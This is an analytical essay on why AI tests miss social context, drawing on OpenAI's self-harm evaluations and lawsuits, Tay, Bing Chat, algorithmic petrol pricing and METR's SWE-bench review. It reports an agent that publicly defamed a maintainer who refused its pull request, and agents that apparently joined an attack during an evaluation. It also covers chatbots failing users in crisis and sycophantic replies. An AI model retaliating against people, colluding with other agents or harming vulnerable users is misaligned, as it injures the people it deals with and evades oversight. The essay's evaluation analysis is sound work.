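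The published record supports the narrower criticism that OpenAI's perfect self-harm scores came from a test that left out most of what makes these conversations dangerous. It does not show whether anyone at OpenAI relied on those scores when deciding to release GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's defence and the other lawsuits

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

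The count of 100 and the complaint can both be accurate, because a chatbot can give a user 100 good replies and ten dangerous ones. By the complaint's own count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, but that total could include directions to a crisis line, so it doesn't show how many mentions were harmful. Judging the conversation would require reading the replies in order.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts bear on a different question, whether he would have died without ChatGPT. Nobody can test this for one person. Many people in crisis use ChatGPT, so some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them, or if it helped others. The evidence that GPT-4o failed in some multi-turn conversations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that such a failure caused Adam's death.

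In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be handled together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight cases that lawyers described in their request, five of them for wrongful death. The people who died were aged 16 to 48.

It is still unclear whether product liability law applies to chatbots. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that this law covers products and not services, and that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In a lawsuit against Character AI, another chatbot company, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular design features. Courts may also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

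In April 2026, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, pursue a lawsuit against OpenAI alongside one brought by his mother's estate in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge saw the cases as raising different questions, since one concerns harm to a user and the other harm to someone else. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

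Hindustan Times reports that the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT advised her to reduce her epilepsy medicine. If it did, a test might have found the danger in a single reply, without a long conversation.

The number of lawsuits grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The attorneys general filed separately on 14 October, but their complaints share large passages. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three lawsuits of its own that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In November, Oregon sued for at least $2 billion in damages and stronger safeguards (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). These lawsuits contain allegations, and the passages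 shared by the state complaints are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

### How many users are in crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

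Such estimates are uncertain because even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in danger. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 5,000 wrongly. A company that counted every flag would report a rate of 0.63%, about four times the true one. OpenAI warns about the same problem and says its estimates may change materially.

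The estimates cover what people wrote, and are not diagnoses. They also cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

### The before-and-after scores

OpenAI updated its default model on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 clinicians. It added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, which already covered self-harm. The table shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies, the estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use, and clinicians' comparison of the new model with GPT-4o.

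| Area | August model, automated test | October model, automated test | Fall in non-compliant replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | About 80% | 42% |

Language models graded the automated tests, as OpenAI explains in the addendum to its GPT-5 safety report. For the last column, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies. Their ratings are valuable, but this was not an outside audit, because the raters belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled, and some of its members also wrote ideal answers or advised on the company's approach.

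The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. On mental health, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%, while the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. This is more puzzling because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the improvement over GPT-4o should have been larger. The clinicians judged different conversations, and they may have wanted more from a reply than compliance with OpenAI's policy.

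Part of the automated gain may also come from how OpenAI built the tests. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, which made a low score for the August model likely. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often either model failed in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 92% does not reflect their disagreement over what a good reply is.

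The tests also kept changing. The August model scored about 51% for emotional reliance in the October report but 69% in the report on GPT-5.1, a later model, so comparisons are more reliable within one report. A newer version of ChatGPT is not always safer for people in distress. In OpenAI's GPT-5.1 report, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance, compared with 94% and 99% for the October model, though it did slightly better on self-harm.

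### Tests in which the conversation can change

In many of OpenAI's earlier multi-turn tests, the model received a prewritten conversation and OpenAI scored only its next reply. Such tests can show how a model responds at the end of a long exchange, but not whether its own replies would have led the conversation to that point.

For GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model has just written. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes these users as realistic but adversarial. OpenAI scores every reply, so the tests can detect a model that starts well but gets worse as the conversation continues.

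The headline number is the share of replies that comply with policy, which can hide how many people a failure would affect. If a model gives 50 replies in each of 100 conversations and scores 99%, it has given 50 unsafe replies. These could all be in one conversation, or there could be one in each of 50 conversations. Reporting the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply would show which had happened.

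GPT-5.3 Instant handled self-harm worse than its predecessor in both the fixed and the simulated conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, after a trial with live users showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and promised to investigate why the results differed.

A live trial can easily miss an increase in bad replies to people in distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a trial with a million messages. If the rate of bad replies to those 500 rose from 2% to 3%, there would be 15 bad replies instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the April 2025 update, OpenAI had trusted favourable live results over its testers' unease. In this case it had measured scores that pointed to a problem, and it should have given the live results less weight because bad replies to such messages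 were so rare.

OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Thinking in its tests with fixed conversations. These are a different type of model from the Instant model, so the result does not show whether OpenAI had fixed the Instant model's decline.

In the Oxford experiment on medical chatbots, simulated users varied less than real participants and did better. A simulated person in crisis may be easier to recognise than a real one who jokes about it, changes the subject or comes back three weeks later.

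### Carrying a warning from one chat to another

A test of a single conversation would still miss the connection between Tom's message on Monday and his question on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a feature meant for such cases. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time.

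OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% in tests of separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, and that its updates improved them by 50% within a single long conversation. The company did not publish the starting rates, but a rate that rises by half and stays within 100% must have started at two thirds or less. So before these updates, ChatGPT gave the intended reply in at most two thirds of OpenAI's difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, or at most half if OpenAI meant 50 percentage points.

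That result is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in challenging long conversations. The two tests probably used different cases and perhaps different standards. A developer can get very different results depending on which difficult conversations it chooses, so neither percentage is much use without the test conversations.

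The notes also create risks. They scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain mistakes about something very sensitive. A user who once asked about suicide for an essay might later get guarded answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday chats with and without the notes, but an average over everyday chats would be weak evidence about that user's experience.

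Outside tests of 2026 products are less detailed. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and rated its risk "unacceptable" in October 2026. *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Oregon's lawsuit cites the results. Given more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the product offered no source of help 25% of the time.

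This second-hand figure is worrying, but it counts prompts and does not show what happened over a long conversation. It is also consistent with OpenAI's scores, because a kind reply that omits a crisis line might pass a test for unsafe content but fail a test for offering help.

### A chatbot that changed after its trial

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, was tested much better than most. Researchers ran a trial of a scripted version with real people and measured how they fared. People wrote all its replies in advance, so a clinician could read them before any user did.

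After a trial, the US National Eating Disorders Association offered the chatbot Tessa to the public. By 2023 Tessa had been changed, and it gave some users advice on losing weight, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association withdrew it. The trial had included the social context, but its result applied only to the scripted version.

Anyone who ran a trial of ChatGPT would face the same problem. OpenAI's reports compare five versions of its Instant model from August 2025 to March 2026, so a six-month trial could be out of date before it finished. Repeating the whole trial after each change would rarely be practical, but some checks are quick. In Tessa's case, a clinician could have sent the new version a saved list of questions from people with eating disorders and looked for dieting advice in the answers.

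## Crowds and other automated systems that react

Rerunning a saved list of questions could have shown that Tessa's answers had changed, but not how users influence one another. After a release, users publish the messages that made a chatbot misbehave, copy one another's tricks and sometimes attack together. Other automated systems may also react to the new one. A test leaves out interaction between users if its participants work separately, and interaction between systems if it runs only one.

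This matters most when a failure is rare but easy to repeat. Suppose one person in 10,000 would think of a sentence that makes a chatbot produce insults. The company tests the chatbot on 500 people, which gives it about a 5% chance of seeing the failure. It then releases the chatbot to 100,000 people, and ten of them find the sentence. If one of them posts it and 2% of users try it, 2,000 people see the insults, and the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 without any change to the software.

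The rule of three cannot be relied on here because it assumes that one user's failure does not make another's more likely. The rule also implies that the company would need to test 30,000 separate users for a 95% chance of finding the sentence. A trick that works for everyone is dangerous even if hardly anyone would have thought of it, so the company would do better to pay a few people to look for such sentences, give whatever they find to other testers, and count how many can repeat it.

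### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Within hours it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline that week.

Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), says the company had built filters, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. In Tay's first 24 hours online, some users mounted a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one.

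Tay's tests included people, but they seem to have lacked a group working together against the chatbot. Microsoft says it stress-tested Tay specifically to make talking to it a positive experience. That is a sensible goal for an entertainment product, but it gives testers little reason to recruit strangers to sabotage the chatbot.

Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a newspaper report that people often turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. XiaoIce had far more users than any user study has participants, but their behaviour was a poor guide to what would happen on Twitter, which is a failure of external validity. Microsoft had changed the country, the language and the platform all at once, so it is unclear how much of the difference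 was due to culture, which some coverage blamed when it called XiaoIce the nicer chatbot.

Microsoft's admission that it missed the attack is credible. Its description of the attack deserves a little more caution, because a company looks better if its chatbot fell to a coordinated effort than if anyone could easily corrupt it. Microsoft did not describe the vulnerability in its apology or say how many people took part, so outsiders can't tell whether a red team would have found the vulnerability in a day or whether finding it took a crowd. On 30 March, five days after the apology, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay posted some drug-related tweets before Microsoft shut it down again.

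### The slower launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft's apology for Tay ended by advising developers to work with many people, often in public, and improve "step by step". The company's next famous chatbot launch looks like an attempt to follow that advice. Tay had been open to all of Twitter on its first day. When Microsoft (2023) announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot in February 2023, it offered a limited preview and a waitlist, and planned to expand to millions of people over the following weeks. The announcement does not link this plan to Tay, so the connection is an inference.

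Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* described a week of use by preview users in more than 169 countries. Users who rated the AI-powered answers gave 71% of them a thumbs-up. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. Microsoft suggested this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes picked up the tone of the user's messages. Some sessions lasted two hours, and people also used the chatbot for "social entertainment", which Microsoft said it had not fully envisioned.

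Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. When it announced the limits, Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limits made real use more like a short test. Users could no longer reach a fifteenth question in one session, so the context in which the chatbot had failed almost never arose. People who enjoyed the long conversations could no longer have them. Microsoft later raised the limit to six turns and let users choose between precise and creative replies.

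One per cent of a million conversations is 10,000, and a single conversation is enough for a screenshot. A waitlist limits how many people can use a chatbot, but anyone can read about it, so a preview user who discovered how to provoke Bing Chat could tell a large audience. By early March, r/Bing was among the largest 5% of Reddit communities, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat one month in* (2023), and some of the chatbot's followers were calling it Sydney.

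The second launch was better than the first because fewer people could encounter a failure in the first week and Microsoft changed the product during the preview. In May, Microsoft (2023) called the preview and real-world testing critical to its success, though it was judging its own decision. Its earlier claim that the learning "can't be done solely in the lab" is only partly right. A tester can ask a chatbot 15 questions in a row in a lab. Microsoft might also have predicted that people would chat to Bing for fun, since it had already built two chatbots for that purpose.

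Microsoft's posts about Bing contain too little information to trace a harm to how Bing was tested. Microsoft did not say which conversations its staff had tried before the launch, and the problems it described were replies in the wrong tone, not injuries.

### Two petrol stations

Software can also react to other software. Petrol stations watch one another's prices, and some now leave pricing to programs that respond to rivals, costs and sales.

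Suppose a small town has two stations, run by Jonas and Petra, and drivers there buy 10,000 litres a day. If both stations take a margin of 10 cents a litre, each sells 5,000 litres and earns €500 a day. If Petra cuts her margin to 8 cents, she sells 8,000 litres and earns €640, while Jonas earns €200. When Jonas matches her, each sells 5,000 litres again and earns €400. Both stay at 8 cents for a week and then go back to 10. If Jonas takes *d* days to match her, the price cut changes Petra's earnings by:

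€140 × d − €100 × 7

If Jonas checks Petra's prices once a week, *d* is 7 and a price cut earns her €280, so she has good reason to make it, and drivers benefit. If his software matches her price within minutes, *d* is close to zero and the cut costs her about €700, so she doesn't make it.

That doesn't keep prices high while Petra still sets hers by hand, because Jonas's software can cut his price and he gets a week of extra sales before she notices. Once Petra buys the software too, neither of them profits from a cut, and the margin stays at 10 cents. The stations haven't exchanged any messages, and nobody has told the software to collude.

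*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern among German petrol stations. Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, which lets pricing software monitor rivals and gave the researchers their data. The software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred this from each station's behaviour.

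Two members of the team explain the method in a separate article. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the researchers looked for abrupt changes in four things:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to the local weather

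For each of these measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. A new manager who watched the market closely could produce the same pattern, but software better explains most of the changes because they came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting it.

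A second difficulty is that stations choose whether to adopt the software. If a station buys it because its trade is already changing, its margins might have risen anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters may help pay for the software. Headquarters is unlikely to base that decision on trade at one station. The method would still give the wrong answer if brands that promoted the software also raised margins in some other way at the same time.

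| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | About 15% higher |
| Adopter with no local rival | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40% higher |

In a 2020 working paper on the same research, Assad reported that in towns with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted and rose by 28% when both did. The average effect was 9% in that version and about 15% in the final one, so the pattern is more dependable than the exact percentages. The percentages refer to the margin, not the price at the pump, so a 40% rise on a margin of 8 cents is about 3 cents a litre.

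The stations' behaviour also fits the example. In markets where every station had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, the kind of response that makes cutting pointless, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. They also could not see whether rivals had bought the same product. If they had, the supplier could have used each station's data to guide the others, which is a different problem from separate programs learning to leave prices alone.

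Even a careful field trial could miss this effect. A supplier that tested its software at one station in each town, with real drivers and real rivals, would see no rise in margins where the other stations still set prices by hand. Comparing these stations with others that had no software would not reveal the effect either. To detect it, the supplier would have to switch whole towns to the software and compare them with towns that had none.

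The supplier might not regard the result as a failure anyway, because its customers are the stations, and it sells them software to raise their profits. Clark and Ershov note that the 15% rise is in line with the gains that developers of such software claim in other settings. The drivers who pay for those gains are not the supplier's customers, so it has no reason to include them in its tests.

There is no record of this software being tested before its release, and developers disclose little about how their programs work. The study is good evidence of how automated systems can together harm people when each alone would have been harmless, but the higher margins have not been traced to a test that left out social context.

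Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets before stations use it. A tester would lower a rival's price and flag any program that retaliates in order to keep prices high. One price cut wouldn't be enough, because competing firms also match a rival's lower price. The tester would have to let the market run and see whether prices stayed high. She would also have to try different combinations of programs, because economic theory suggests that some increase competition and others reduce it. With five products on the market, there are 15 possible combinations for a two-station town and 35 for a three-station one. A computer could test them all, but only if the tester knew which products the stations used, and Clark and Ershov want authorities to find that out first.

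### Code that passes the tests

Anyone may read the code of an open-source project and propose changes to it. A proposed change is called a pull request, and the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to merge it into the code that everyone uses. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs with little supervision, now submit pull requests too.

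SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for such agents, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent gets credit if its change, or patch, passes a set of automated tests, and no maintainer reviews it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five language models. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

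The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than with automated tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

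Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Better automated tests might have caught these failures, so they result from ordinary gaps in testing. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These problems are closer to the kind caused by missing social context, since the maintainers have to read and repair the code later.

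The agents may still be able to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers could not run their usual automated checks, which made reviewing harder, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR found weak signs that scores from maintainers were rising more slowly than scores from automated tests, but the difference was no longer significant when METR compared only the leading model of each period.

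Even METR's version of the test stops when the maintainer makes a decision, so it does not show how the agent responds to rejection.

### An agent whose patch was refused

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for setting up agents on personal computers. The pull request was for a possible minor speed improvement, and the project had labelled the issue "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request.

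Shambaugh had several reasons for refusing the code. Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, and the task's label meant that the project had set it aside for new programmers. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that Shambaugh also said the code was not good enough and that he would have refused it from anyone. The label is the most relevant of these reasons to the benchmark. A maintainer could fix a small problem like this herself, but she leaves it open so that a beginner can learn how the project works. An agent that solves it passes the test but takes that opportunity away from the beginner.

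The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it in the pull request discussion. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed next steps that included watching for his response and possibly appealing to the other maintainers. The agent later posted an apology and kept sending pull requests to other projects.

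The posts and the pull request were public, so there is little doubt about what appeared. It is less clear how much a person was involved. In a follow-up, Shambaugh showed from the activity log that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have told it to retaliate.

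*The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, in The Decoder, reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously. He said that he had given the agent little guidance, and had neither started the post nor read it before it appeared. He says that when the agent told him about the criticism, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for another six days. His account is weak evidence, because he is anonymous and has a reason to deny responsibility. Slashdot quotes Shambaugh's estimate of a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh thinks the agent most likely acted on its own, influenced by a file describing its personality. OpenClaw's standard version of that file tells the agent that it is "becoming someone" and may rewrite the file as it learns.

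Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual, though he estimated that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side. It also led to a second failure when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that its reporter had produced with AI and that Shambaugh had never said. The site admitted this and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh worries about cases where no editor is involved, for instance if an employer asks a chatbot about him and it relies on the agent's post.

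Nobody has shown that the operator chose this agent because of a benchmark score, so the attack cannot be traced to a narrow test. But a test for this behaviour would be easy to build. A developer could have a simulated maintainer refuse an agent's working patch because the task is for beginners, and provide a mock blog to see whether the agent uses it. She would have to repeat this with the kinds of personality files that people really write. If 300 refusals passed without an attack, the rate would probably be no higher than 1%. That could still mean 1,000 attacks in every 100,000 refusals, so a product with many users would need many more trials.

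A test of one agent also leaves out its interactions with other agents. Ten agents working in the same place form 45 pairs, and the agents in any pair could exchange information or copy a bad idea from each other. Such behaviour can arise even during testing. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation that July.

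### When maintainers stop answering

Maintainers react to agents as a group too, partly because reviewing code takes time even when the code is good. Suppose a volunteer can review ten pull requests a week. People send her ten, and she merges the seven that are good. Agents then begin sending another 40 a week, half of them good. She now has 27 good patches, but can't tell which they are without reading them. If she picks ten of the 50 at random, she will merge about five. The project gets fewer improvements, and only about two of the ten human contributors hear back from her.

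Scoring each patch separately would show none of this. The agents in the example do about as well as METR found after its adjustment, and each good patch would have helped the project if it had arrived alone. The harm comes from the number of patches and the limit on one person's time.

Shambaugh says that matplotlib and many other projects are struggling with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. These contributions take up maintainers' time, and some maintainers also feel a loss of human connection. Wasser (2026), in *When the Human Disappears*, reports that fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference kept coming back to this loss as they talked for over two hours about how AI tools were changing open source. They are not a representative sample, but their complaint helps explain the "Good first issue" label. A maintainer who spends an hour correcting a beginner may gain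 a colleague, but she has less to gain from correcting an agent whose owner never reads the reply.

Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, writes that a growing list of maintainers no longer accept pull requests at all, though a personal blog is weak evidence of how common this is. METR lists as a limitation of its own study that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from a time when maintainers would read a stranger's patch. Projects that no longer do so will not merge patches from an agent with a perfect score on the benchmark, or from a student hoping to make her first contribution.

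## Tests that put people and institutions back in

Developers can put social context back into testing in five ways. They can ask the people involved, run conversations with scripted or simulated users, study real participants under controlled conditions, hold a field trial, or release the system in stages and watch what happens. The methods become slower and more expensive roughly in that order. Asking is the cheapest, and it can uncover facts that a benchmark leaves out. For example, a developer could learn by phoning a few maintainers that they have stopped accepting pull requests, which she cannot learn from SWE-bench Verified.

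### Asking before testing

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe how an organisation can decide what to test by asking the people who will use a system, answer for it or live with its results. They illustrate this with a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job. Its HR staff hire for the job in 20 regions, under time pressure, and can ask a chatbot about the applicants. In outline, the evaluators would:

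1. Collect what is already on paper, such as the supplier's documents and the hiring policy.
2. Interview HR staff and managers to find out how hiring really works. A language model can summarise the documents, but informal workarounds usually come out only in conversation.
3. Turn each worry into something measurable. A manager who asks whether the tool saves time or creates rework is asking about productivity.
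4. Describe how the software could cause the result. A ranking puts some applications at the top, and a hurried screener may read only those.
5. Write a "Context Brief" that separates the questions a computer test can answer from those that require watching people at work.

An hour with three loan officers at the invented bank would probably reveal that they have to justify approving a loan with a red score but not refusing one. The method mainly requires staff time. It fails when the people who know about a problem are absent or keep quiet. Brokers who coach applicants would not come to the meeting, and an officer may not admit to her employer that she has stopped reading the notes.

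Even a perfect brief is only a plan for tests that somebody still has to run. The paper is a proposal, and the rail example does not show that organisations with such a brief find more problems than those without one.

### Conversations with simulated users

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a test as interactive if it tracks how an exchange develops or how it affects the user over time. This definition can include automated tests with no human participants, but it excludes studies in which people rate single replies.

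Some behaviour is harmful only when it is repeated. If a chatbot tells a lonely man once that he can always talk to it, the message is kind, but forty such messages may keep him from phoning anyone else.

To simulate a conversation, a tester writes a scenario and a character, has one language model play the character talking to the model being tested, and has another score the transcript. This is cheap enough to do on a large scale. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 six-turn conversations between ten leading models and simulated teenagers and adults. They scored 809 behaviours, such as guiding a student towards her own solution (desirable) or doing the task for her without explanation (harmful). The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

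Those percentages do not describe ordinary use, because the scenarios give the simulated users adversarial goals. The automated judge also makes mistakes. When human experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, or five in six. Suppose the experts were always right and the judge erred equally often in both directions. If a model really avoids harm in a share *r* of conversations, its score will be:

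score = (5/6) × r + (1/6) × (1 − r)

A model that was always right would score 83%, one that was always wrong would score 17%, and a true gap of nine percentage points between two models would shrink to six. The benchmark could still rank models correctly, but its scores would not give developers accurate failure rates.

For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations for opening messages that had drawn flattery, claims to have feelings, offers to replace human company and similar replies. Their final set had 969 messages: 322 as users wrote them and 647 rewritten by language models. They then checked the replies of 26 models against a code of conduct they developed with advice from psychologists.

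xAI's Grok-3 broke the code in 67.3% of checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke it in 13.8%. Since one message can trigger several checks, Grok-4.7 still broke at least one rule on 32.2% of messages. Across three Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026, the violation rate fell only slightly, from 30.8% to 28.6%. Letting models reason for longer before replying did not help.

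These rates are also for hard cases, since at least one of three older models had failed each check. Grok-4.7's developers could have trained it on the messages, which had been public since May. But it also did well on 229 longer conversations that the researchers kept private, so familiarity with the test is unlikely to explain all the improvement.

Models broke the code more often in the longer conversations. The researchers had chosen those conversations because ChatGPT broke a rule in a later reply, so the increase does not measure the effect of length alone. The later messages were also written in reply to ChatGPT, so the fifth turn can include messages from people who would have given up on a colder chatbot.

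Both benchmarks score what models write, so they can show that a chatbot offers to replace a user's friends, but not whether the user stops seeing them. Simulated users are also a problem because, in the Oxford experiment, they did better than real participants and poorly predicted which cases people would find hard.

Making the messages look realistic may not solve this. Huang and colleagues asked annotators which of two messages a real user had written. When the other message was a rewrite that had passed a naturalness check, the annotators were right only 29% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the rewrites seemed more human than the real messages. A simulated patient could likewise be convincing and still describe a headache better than most people would.

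### Studies with real participants

In a controlled study, researchers replace simulated users with real people and randomly assign them to different versions of a system or to none. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring people's beliefs, feelings, and actions, and the quality of what they produce with the model. In the experiments on sycophancy, for example, researchers counted apologies in participants' letters.

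Such studies need not cost much. The Oxford experiment paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time would have added to that. The bigger weakness is that participants know they are in a study, which usually lasts a single session. Chat logs show natural behaviour over longer periods, but researchers can rarely tell from them what caused it, and outsiders can seldom get them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one study that combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users.

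They also suggest a way to get more use out of expensive human studies. If an experiment shows that a certain kind of reply changes what people do, a developer can automatically count such replies in each new version. For example, people were less willing to apologise after a chatbot endorsed their behaviour, so a rise in endorsements would be a reason to hold back an update. The developer would have to repeat the experiment occasionally, because users may learn to discount a chatbot's praise.

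Two programmes aim to run human studies on a much larger scale. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans a "testing sandbox" in which panels of people do assigned tasks at home with commercial AI products. Participants would describe how they used, adapted or abandoned the product, and a "metrics hub" would turn their accounts into regular indicators for organisations (Schwartz and Waters, 2026, *Real-World AI Evaluation*). The sandbox is still at the planning stage. Reva Schwartz also co-wrote the paper on context specification and the earlier *Reality Check*, so the three papers are not independent support for the approach. Panel members at home have no quota to meet and no manager to answer to, so the sandbox could miss what went wrong at the invented bank.

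NIST's ARIA programme has got further. In its pilot, testers tried seven applications in three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. According to Amironesei and colleagues, people then labelled the conversations and the testers filled in questionnaires. In a design document, NIST envisages field tests in which several thousand people, some of them in a control group, would take part over multiple sessions. The tests would aim to find out what users encounter and whom it helps or harms.

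NIST presents the pilot as a demonstration that model testing, red teaming and field testing can work together. It is still developing ways to report the uncertainty in ARIA's scores, and in September 2026 it published a planning manual for others who want to run similar tests. ARIA's "field testing" is closer to a controlled study than to a field trial, because NIST sets the tasks. Testers can say whether a meal plan looks useful, but the test does not record what a person with diabetes goes on to eat at home.

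### A field trial in Kenyan clinics

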